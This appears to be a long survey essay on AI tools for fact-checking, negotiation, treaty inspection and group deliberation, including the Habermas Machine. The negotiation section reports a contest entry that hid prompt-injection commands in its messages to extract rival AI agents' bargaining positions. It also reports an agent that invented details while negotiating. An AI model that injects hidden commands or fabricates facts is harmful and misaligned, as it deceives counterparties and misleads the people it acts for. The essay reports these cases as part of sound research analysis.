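Li and Bakker's raw display rates, in turn, put AI notes at a disadvantage. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human had usually written first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes. Counting only people who rated every note on a post removes much of this disadvantage, and the AI notes then come out slightly ahead. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%. The AI notes' advantage was about 10 points on a 100-point scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, and about 1 point among right-leaning raters.

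Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral tone. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, so these results don't show that AI notes are more accurate. Raters also called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones. In one of R Street Institute's examples, a note accurately stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there.

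SpaceXAI, which runs both X and the Grok models, now owns the largest AI note writer, Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who work there, report that in June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of people's ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a note. Two versions of Grok draft notes, other models reject weak drafts, and a final model deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings.

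Speed matters because a note can only affect what happens after it appears. If three-quarters of a post's reposts come before the note, a 46% drop in the rest cuts the total by only about 12%. In June, half the posts in the largest feed available to AI writers were more than three hours old when they entered it. R Street Institute found that, after being written, AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict and human notes took 6.3. Forethought's design would save most of that time by displaying notes based on predicted reactions and correcting them later using real ones, but people would no longer approve notes before the public saw them.

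That approval can help even when it works imperfectly. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a proposed note wrongly dated a video of a protest in Boston to 2017. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. If notes were displayed automatically, everyone who saw the video would have seen the error.

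A shortage of human attention now limits Community Notes. More than 70% of the notes in R Street Institute's data, whether written by AI or people, were still waiting for enough ratings. In February 2026, X tried having AI draft notes and people suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim, but X displayed these notes less often than purely human or purely AI ones because too few people took part.

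AI might also be driving volunteers away. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes research in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, perhaps because people could ask the chatbot instead. Miller and colleagues say that AI notes add to human ones, and point out that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human-proposed note. That doesn't prove their claim, because a volunteer who sees a decent AI note may not write another. R Street Institute's count is better evidence, since human notes held roughly steady while AI output grew. But the count stops in March 2026, before the Community Writer reached its present share.

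### Persuasive and less accurate

The skills that help AI check claims also help it persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, that tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues. The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made.

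Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if an ordinary conversation moved someone's opinion by 10 points, a 51% boost would make it about 15. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using bigger models mattered less. The training and prompts worked by getting models to find and use more information, but where they increased persuasion they also systematically reduced accuracy. This may simply be because a model pushed to state more facts gets more of them wrong, so it doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones.

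Community Notes can do little about this, because a private conversation with a chatbot leaves no public post to correct. Of Forethought's five tools, the tests of AI models fit best, because an outsider can hold thousands of conversations with a model and check its claims, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But prompts alone made a large difference in their study, so a model that passes the tests in its standard form may behave worse when a campaign writes its instructions.

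The same pressure applies, in a milder form, to AI note-writers. SpaceXAI trained one version of Grok on what raters had previously found helpful, which could teach it to sound trustworthy as well as to be right. Notes must satisfy both political sides, which limits this problem but doesn't protect against a mistake that appeals to everyone. Li and Bakker found that raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, but this doesn't resolve the worry, because their AI writer used off-the-shelf models and the result depended on raters noticing the errors.

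### Who checks the checker

Anyone who controls a fact-checker that most people trust has a lot of influence over what those people believe. Community Notes limits this influence by displaying a note only if raters with different views support it, but it does less to prevent bias in which claims get corrected. Suppose politicians from two parties each make 100 false claims, and a dominant AI writer corrects 80 from the first party and 20 from the second. Every note could be accurate and win approval from both sides, but readers would still wrongly conclude that the first party makes more false claims. The R Street Institute warns that a few high-volume operators, whose identities and models are largely unknown, could introduce a consistent slant.

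The usual reply is that methods and records can be open. X publishes the algorithm and the data behind it so that anyone can audit them, and SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer's code and prompts. With this data, a researcher could count the corrections for each party and find the slant. Outside analysts wrote in a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, that their study was possible only because of this openness. They added that public criticism of slow notes had led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method that November.

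Openness addresses hidden bias in the scoring well, but only partly addresses the concentration of power. Outsiders can learn little from a published prompt about what extra training has taught a model, and a company can later withdraw access to its data. Openness also helps only if someone with time and skill keeps checking, and if readers hear what they find.

Forethought suggests that reliability trackers let users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. This would reduce any single checker's power, but supporters of a dishonest politician could choose sources that always clear the politician, which would weaken the penalty for lying. Rival checkers could avoid some of this by scoring the same published list of claims, so that readers could see which claims the checkers disagree about and why.

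## Automated negotiation and the checking of agreements

Two AI companies that would rather slow down than race still have to agree on who slows down, for how long and in return for what, and then check that each is keeping the deal. Forethought's 2026 sketches include AI tools for negotiating such agreements and for checking compliance.

### From a private briefing to a proposal

Suppose a company called Birch wants its rival, Aster, to postpone a large training run by six months. In Forethought's design, each company first briefs an AI delegate, which bargains for that company alone, unlike the delegates that deliberate for citizens. Aster's delegate reads the company's internal plans and asks executives about anything they leave unclear, such as how much revenue the delay would cost and whether the executives would accept computing time instead of money.

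The delegates then negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, run by a third party that both companies trust. Aster's delegate might tell the mediator that a four-month delay would do Aster almost no harm, because a shipment of chips is late. The mediator doesn't pass this on to Birch, but it can use the fact when it searches combinations of dates, payments and exemptions for a package that both companies would like. If an important question comes up that a delegate can't answer, the delegate asks its executives. Otherwise it returns to them with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult. The executives accept the proposal, refuse it or ask for changes.

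Two governments bargaining over a training limit could follow the same steps, with ministries writing the briefings. Forethought concedes that nobody can yet provide the security that such high-stakes negotiations would need, and suggests practising on small matters such as the temperature of an office. Even with perfect security, the mediator's proposal would itself leak some private information. If the mediator suggests a delay of exactly four months at a low price, Birch can guess that a four-month delay would cost Aster little.

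### What no mediator can fix

Suppose the six-month delay would cost Aster $300 million and be worth $500 million to Birch. Any payment from Birch to Aster between those figures would leave both better off. A mediator that accepted both companies' figures and split the difference would set the price at $400 million. But Aster could raise the price to $450 million by claiming that the delay would cost it $400 million, and Birch could lower it by understating what the delay is worth. If both exaggerate enough, the mediator will conclude that no deal is possible.

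Better AI cannot remove this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller and one buyer who each know their own value for an item and regard the other's as a random draw from a known range. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no procedure can do all of the following when both sides act in their own interest:

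- complete the trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- leave each side expecting to do at least as well as it would by staying away
- manage without money from outside.

The proof covers every possible way of bargaining, including Forethought's delegates and mediator. A hypothetical mediator could reproduce any procedure by privately asking each side for its value, working out how that side would have played, and carrying out the result. It is therefore enough to prove that no such mediator can succeed.

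The standard example has both values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which here could mean $0 to $1 billion. The deal is worth making half the time, and the possible gain averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best achievable procedure completes the trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Writing x for the gap between the two values, the average gain is then

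∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

which is 27/32, or 84%, of the possible 1/6.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. When both play well, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. Aster would ask for $450 million and Birch would offer about $417 million, so a deal worth $200 million would fall through.

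The procedure completes only 56% of the worthwhile deals, but it captures 84% of the gains because the deals it loses are the least valuable ones. An outsider could pay both sides enough to make honesty worthwhile, but in this example the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, equal to the total gains from trade.

The theorem is less discouraging for deals that are obviously good. If everyone knows that the delay is worth at least $600 million to Birch and costs Aster at most $500 million, a fixed price of $550 million always works. So if a slowdown is as valuable to both sides as its supporters believe, and both sides know it, private information about costs should not prevent a deal. Private information is a bigger obstacle when the companies are unsure whether slowing down is worth it.

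Negotiating over more than one item can also help. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties bargaining over two different assets. When each party owns one asset, full efficiency becomes possible if the two are worth more together, because each side wants to complete the pair. It remains impossible if the assets are partial substitutes. When one party owns both assets, these results are reversed. An agreement that joined Aster's chips to Birch's power supply might therefore be easier to reach than one about a single delay.

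Figueroa and Skreta also cite earlier research in which linking many independent decisions brings the result close to full efficiency. Roughly, a company can claim that any one clause would be ruinous, but a mediator can reject that claim when the company makes it about all 100 clauses. People would struggle to track that many linked concessions, so an AI mediator might make the method practical.

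AI could also reduce obstacles to agreement that the theorem leaves out. A treaty with ten open issues and four options for each has 4^10 possible packages, just over a million. Diplomats can discuss perhaps a few dozen, while software given both sides' priorities could score them all in seconds. Many talks may fail because the parties run out of time or never find the right package, rather than because they bluff, and AI can help a lot in those cases.

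### Delegates and mediators in experiments

The closest thing to a real trial of delegates is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company had Claude interview 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. It then let one Claude agent per person bargain in a chat channel. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. On average they rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. (Stronger models got better prices than weaker ones, which matters for who gets the best advice.)

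Nobody approved the deals before the agents made them. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another invented details about moving house. Forethought's approval step should catch a purchase like the snowboard, but it might not catch something a delegate made up while negotiating. If a government's delegate invented a fact about its country's chips, that could do a lot of damage.

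Delegates also have to deal with other delegates that try to exploit them. In an MIT-run competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and faced one another in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy or a job offer. Warm negotiators got less from each deal but reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the tenancy and job cases. Dominant negotiators got better terms when they reached a deal, but created less total value for the two sides.

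The entry that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing AI agents reveal their bargaining positions. Those agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. Two countries negotiating only once over a training limit might care less about such ratings. The overall winner prepared at length before bargaining and included safeguards to keep its preparations secret. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top on every main measure. Newer models may resist injection better, but opponents will always have a reason to attack an agent that knows its client's lowest acceptable terms.

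People don't necessarily want to give an AI delegate much freedom. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games and could use a different assistant in each: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their plans, and a delegate whose actions they couldn't veto. All three assistants ran on the same model. Afterwards, 44% of people preferred the adviser and only 19% preferred the delegate.

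Groups without AI in an earlier study had captured 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this to 62%, while the adviser and coach made almost no difference. Chance probably exaggerated the 8-point gain. It was not statistically significant after a correction for testing three tools, and it put these groups above the 60% that groups made up entirely of AI agents reached in simulation, even though people wrote more than half of the accepted offers themselves.

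Zhu and colleagues blame people for filtering out good advice. They may be right, since accepted offers made with the adviser's help created about 20% more value than accepted offers people made alone. But each turn lasted only 60 seconds, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to answer. Executives with a week to study a proposal might make better use of advice. Forethought's design also has people judge a whole package at the end, rather than decide at every move.

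*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Forethought's idea of telling secrets only to the mediator. The researchers had copies of ten recent models trade with each other and varied what each agent knew about the others. Sometimes an agent learned only a ranking, such as which goods its partner preferred, and sometimes exact values. The table shows the share of possible gains the agents achieved.

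| Game | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swapping goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Two agents swapping goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

An agent that knows the exact values can find a good trade more easily, but it can also see how hard it can push. In the auctions, sellers asked for more and buyers run by most models offered less, so deals that would have helped both sides fell through. When Erdogan and colleagues instead gave the exact values to a mediator and told it to maximise the total gain, its proposals came close to the best possible. When the mediator had little information, it did worse than agents that talked directly to each other.

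This result favours a well-informed mediator, but the researchers gave the mediator the true values. Real parties would have reasons to lie, which Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed. The experiment therefore tests whether the mediator can find a good package but does not test whether parties would brief it honestly.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 164 people played an online seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey. An AI system always played the buyer, and the mediator, if there was one, could see both sides' priorities. Talks failed 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 54% with none and 58% with an untrained human, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers' messages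 became less negative after it intervened. Calmer talks are useful, but the participants had only a bonus of a few dollars at stake, and diplomatic talks rarely fail because nobody thought of a compromise.

AI may be better suited to the briefing stage. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people prepared for mediation with an AI system and 18 with a human mediator. Average trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 with AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. The groups were small, and a foreign minister would risk more than these participants did by confiding in an AI system.

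### An inspector that reports only the answer

Suppose Aster accepts a deal, and Birch wants to know whether Aster is training the model in secret. Aster won't let a rival's engineers read its records, which contain its best ideas. In Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring, the two companies jointly hire an AI auditor and agree beforehand on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads Aster's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports the answers to both companies, along with its assessment of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards the operator deletes Aster's data from the auditor's servers, whereas a human inspector would still know what they had learned, even if they promised not to share it.

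Such an auditor is one form of structured transparency. Forethought also wants to use the idea for public oversight, with an AI system in a sealed environment comparing an institution's public statements with its internal records. It gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A regulator could use a similar tool to check whether an AI company's published safety results match its private ones. The simplest version seems achievable now, because it only helps existing oversight bodies read documents they can already demand, and officials still review the most serious findings. Checking a rival that is forging its records is much harder, as Forethought acknowledges.

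### Why inspections sink arms treaties

Trustworthy inspectors matter because arms agreements often fail over inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring under a deal must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Their mathematical model makes the first condition precise. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state keeps a deal that has no inspections if

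[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side's spies or satellites detect it if it doesn't succeed. R is the reward a cheating state would lose, G is what it would gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 10% for p, 60 for G, 1 for k and 20 for R, the temptation on the right is 5. If d is 10%, the expected penalty on the left is 3.8 and the state cheats, but if d is 30%, the penalty rises to 7.4 and the state complies.

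Inspectors could raise the chance of detecting a violation from 10% to 30%. But they might also learn where the inspected state is weak, which improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. If the improvement is large enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The inspected state can anticipate this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

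Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor itself.

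*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, because they need a lot of chips, power and cooling. But the records that would show whether a run broke the rules could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

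### Trusting the model and the machine

An AI inspector addresses this problem because it can report the answer without revealing the secrets around it. Whether it solves the problem depends on what else the two sides would have to trust.

Both governments would have to trust the model's judgement and neutrality. They could each run their own tests on an open-weight model, but even with full access to its parameters they couldn't learn everything it might do. They would also have to trust the hardware to run only the agreed program, with no hidden way to send data out. If a company from one country designed the chips, the other country would have good reason to worry. The two governments might settle on simple chips that both can take apart, though these would be slower.

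The inspector's answers could leak secrets too. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one site among a million, so the parties would need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone asks them. Mistakes would also add up. An inspector that checked 100 innocent data centres each month and falsely accused 1% of them would make about one false accusation a month.

The inspected state also supplies the evidence, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. The inspector would need to compare the records with evidence that is harder to fake, such as power use and a physical count of the chips. No inspector, however capable, can check the records of a data centre it doesn't know about.

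Daley gives another reason for doubt. Better AI can infer more from the same data, so it improves spying as well as monitoring. States may respond by sharing less, which makes their compliance less certain and leads the other side to demand more access. He proposes "filterability": monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

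His worry applies most strongly to data that reaches the other side's analysts, and less to data that stays in a sealed machine, provided the seal holds. An AI inspector therefore looks most useful for narrow questions about known sites, when satellites and power records already make a large hidden site unlikely. That would still be an improvement, since Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers did accept inspections in the rare cases where these revealed little. AI could also help states monitor each other from outside by reading satellite images and trade records, which is probably the easier route to an agreement, judging by history.

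The checks would have to happen during training because, as Daley points out, discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model is too late to serve as a warning. The parties would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond. Forethought's proposed AI arbitrator could settle such questions for two companies, with courts to enforce its rulings, but no court can force two nuclear powers to comply.

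### Cartels and coups

A tool that helps rivals trust each other can also help them cooperate at everyone else's expense, as with Birch's payment to Aster. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because doing so usually harms customers. A safety pause and a cartel could look the same to outsiders, and a confidential mediator would make them harder to tell apart.

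Forethought also worries about coup plots. The first plotter to speak takes a great risk. A confidential mediator could remove that risk by asking many officers in private whether they would join, and revealing their answers only if enough said yes. The same method could help AI companies that would each stop if enough others did, so it is hard to build a tool that helps the companies but not the plotters.

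Forethought responds by supporting only "defence-favoured" coordination technology, which does more to protect society than to help people attack it. It expects someone to build these tools anyway, probably with less care. It also argues that the public could use them to organise against a clique, and that some versions, such as open discussion tools, are hard to misuse. But it admits it doesn't yet know which versions are best.

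The point about the public is somewhat persuasive, since small groups already coordinate more easily than large ones. But small groups are also better at keeping secrets, so confidential tools may help them more. Open versions of the tools are the hardest to misuse, but they are the least useful to rivals who need to protect secrets.

One compromise would be to keep the briefings secret and publish the deals. A competition regulator could then examine Aster and Birch's agreement before it took effect, without learning how much the delay would cost either company. Plotters could avoid a publication rule by running an open-weight model themselves, but they would still need an operator or a machine that they all trusted with evidence of treason.

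## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussion

People may need a mediator even when they have nothing to trade. For example, when a government asks a group of residents for advice on AI, the residents start with different opinions but have to settle on a text. They usually do this through deliberation, a discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their views before a decision.

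In October 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), which describes an AI system that mediates group discussions. The team named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher who studied how free and equal people can reach agreement through argument. Group members each communicate privately with the machine and never speak to each other.

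### From five opinions to one statement

Five people might, for example, consider whether AI companies should need a government licence to train their most powerful models. Each has five minutes to write an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model then drafts 16 possible group statements from the five texts.

A second, much smaller model takes one member's opinion and one draft as input and estimates how much that member would like the draft. Repeating this for every member and draft produces a predicted ranking of all 16 drafts for each member. The software uses these rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winning draft.

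According to an explainer called *habermas machine*, the system runs this process several times to produce four statements. The members then rank these themselves, and a real election picks the winner. They write private criticisms of the winner, the machine uses these to draft revised statements, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. All this takes about 15 minutes per question.

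Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The team trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the ranking model on those participants' rankings.

The machine can introduce ideas that no group member proposed. In one session on compulsory voting, for example, it suggested that the government should find ways to raise turnout without coercion, which was new to the group, according to the explainer. Human mediators do this too, and a good compromise is often new to everyone. But some of the ideas a group endorses may then come from the software.

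### How the election works

Every election in the system, simulated or real, uses the Schulze method, which compares the options two at a time. In the licensing example, suppose statement A calls for licences, B would only require companies to notify the government before training a model, and C opposes licences.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
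| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Only one member puts B first. But B beats A by 3 to 2, because the two supporters of C also prefer B to A, and B beats C by 3 to 2, because the two supporters of A also prefer B to C. The Schulze method always elects an option that beats every rival one-on-one, so B wins. Counting only first choices would give a tie between A and C. The system that many places call ranked-choice voting would eliminate B first and then elect C, even though most of the group prefers B to C.

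Sometimes no option beats all the others. In a group of nine, A might beat B by 7 to 2, B beat C by 6 to 3, and C beat A by 5 to 4. With three options, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of these victories, so A wins.

The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all 16. If the machine had produced two versions of C and the group counted only first choices, C's two supporters might each pick a different version, and A would win. Under the Schulze method, B would still win.

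### What the experiments found

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions on writing a group statement and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

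The machine beat amateur mediators by a modest margin. The comparison also left out the criticism stage, so it tested who could write the better first draft, which is only part of a mediator's job. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members' stronger endorsement of them remained after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and more informative, but there was no significant difference in its judgements of how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

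Criticism helped improve the statements. In three further sets of groups, 64–68% of members' final choices favoured the revised statement over the first one. To check whether members simply liked a text they had worked on, the team also compared revisions that used the criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked those that used the criticisms higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on the smaller side of an issue from the share on the larger side. In a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after groups used the machine. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so this is roughly equivalent to one person doing so in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

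Division didn't change in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But human mediators seem to have brought groups together about as well as the machine did. This suggests that mediation itself reduced division, and that the machine's main advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds.

### The minority's share of the text

A system designed to win approval could just write what the majority wants. To check this, the team converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured where it fell between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question. They could then estimate how much each side's opinions had influenced the group statement.

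Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because members who disliked the first statement had more to criticise. These weights are good evidence that the machine didn't ignore dissenters, although a single yes-to-no scale can't measure whether a statement reflected their reasons.

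People's own views still moved somewhat towards the majority. Majorities grew in 29–32% of discussions, depending on the set of groups, and minorities grew in 20–26%. Perhaps people accept a majority's conclusion more readily once they see their objection taken seriously in the text. Supporters would consider that good mediation, though a suspicious dissenter might see it as polite persuasion. The team found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw favoured the majority view.

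### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. In April and May 2023, the team ran an online version with 200 people who reflected the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. They did not hear from expert witnesses, although expert testimony is a large part of a normal assembly.

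Opinion across the whole assembly shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
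| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit didn't move at all. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could be chance.

Several of these shifts were towards the political left, so it matters whether the machine pushed people. Groups whose statements leaned towards "yes" did not move significantly further towards "yes". This is reassuring, but a test of this size could have missed a small effect. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results can't show whether the same people would have moved the same way with a human mediator, or after an hour of thinking on their own.

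### Binding decisions and hostile users

No council or ministry had promised to act on the statements from these discussions, so participants had little reason to bargain hard or mislead the machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

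In the licensing example, the two members who want C could cheat by pretending that B is their last choice. A would then beat B by 4 to 1, B would still beat C, and C would still beat A, which under the Schulze method leaves A and C tied for first place. The trick is risky because it replaces a certain compromise with a tie between their favourite and the option they like least. According to the explainer, the team chose the Schulze method partly because it resists such tactics. But members can also exaggerate in their written opinions, and no voting rule prevents that.

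The surveys took place immediately before and after the discussions, so they don't show whether changes of view lasted. The experiments also provide little evidence about live conversation, where people can interrupt, ask questions and come to like each other. The 2026 paper cites separate research on a Stanford video platform, whose users rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as discussions with a human one. That moderator managed the conversation but did not write group statements.

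Current language models would almost certainly write better drafts than Chinchilla, the older model the machine uses, but they might not be better at predicting what a particular person will like. The machine's small ranking model predicted participants' choices better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024 that had no special training for the task. Anyone rebuilding the system should repeat that test rather than assume that a stronger general model will predict better. The team has published its data, which makes this easier.

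### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard for democratic institutions to achieve wide participation, careful deliberation and political equality at the same time. An election lets everyone take part and counts every vote equally, but voters don't have to think much about the issues. An online forum is open to all and allows real argument, but well-organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal say and time to think, but few people can take part.

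The 2026 paper argues that AI mediation could ease all three tensions. As an example of good but slow public consultation, it describes how American patients, doctors and other citizens helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. People widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

The claim about participation rests on scale, because a language model can read a thousand opinions in one go, while a human mediator can't combine that many. According to the paper, a single statement for a thousand people might be bland or include opinions that nobody had expressed, so it suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would combine these in clusters of ten tables, then combine the ten cluster statements into one. Residents could inspect the text at every stage.

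This could disadvantage minorities. If 30% of residents oppose a plan and the organisers assign seats at random, opponents will form a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If the statements from the other 95 tables record only what most people there wanted, opposition will nearly disappear after the first round. The method needs table statements that report disagreement, and nobody has shown that the machine would preserve that disagreement through three rounds of compression.

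Prediction errors can also undermine equality between members. Every simulated ballot counts the same, but the ranking model fills in the ballots. If it wrongly predicted that B's one supporter preferred C, C would beat B by 3 to 2 and win. Members later cast their own votes, but only on the drafts that survived. The 2026 paper warns that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or explain themselves poorly, and suggests letting members see and correct the predictions.

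The original machine doesn't check facts, so it can turn five people's shared mistake into a well-written group statement. The paper proposes adding an AI assistant that uses vetted sources to answer questions or helps people express their views. This seems useful, but anyone who controls the assistant could steer the discussion before it begins.

The experiments support the equality claim best, but only for groups of up to five. Larger groups would also be limited by how much time people have. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes having AI systems deliberate for people, points out that faster mediation does not reduce the reading and writing each participant has to do. If a thousand people each spent 15 minutes on one question, they would spend 250 hours in total.

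### Agreement as a target

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but doubts that a machine for generating consensus is the right kind of help. He questions what sort of agreement it produces, whether it includes everyone's moral views, and how it affects people's autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the argument from Habermas's own theory. Habermas thought people must be open to agreement to argue honestly, but he didn't think every discussion should aim to end in agreement.

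A statement that "government should take AI's risks seriously while supporting innovation" might win everyone's approval without helping a legislator decide about licences. A precise account of why the group split 3 to 2 would be more useful, but a system trained to maximise approval may not write one.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the values built into the machine's design. In the experiments, a language model wrote the questions from 175 examples supplied by the team, which then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. One example was whether people should read horoscopes. Palomo Hernández notes that the examples could have included the regulation of large technology companies, a subject in which Google has an obvious interest. He argues that citizens in a democracy should control the agenda, including what counts as too extreme to discuss.

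He also objects to how little the participants do. For each question, they write twice and evaluate drafts twice, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. In his view, they just supply input for the machine.

Some of these criticisms apply more to the experiments than to the machine. For example, Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could choose its own question. His description of the design as utilitarian, because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, fits a 2022 predecessor. The 2024 version uses rankings, which ignore how strongly each person feels. His criticism about isolation is harder to answer because it concerns a central feature of the method.

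*Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM by the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, makes a similar complaint. Sætra thinks that much of the value of deliberation comes from friction between people, and points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. People might also assume a machine is neutral and so question its statements less. But people may be more honest in private, when nobody at the table can judge them. Whether friction or privacy matters more probably depends on the task. Strangers commenting on a draft regulation may not need to trust each other as neighbours who must live with a decision do.

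The 2026 paper replies that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject. It adds that common ground can include a clear description of what a group disagrees about. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that developers could prompt the machine to highlight disagreement.

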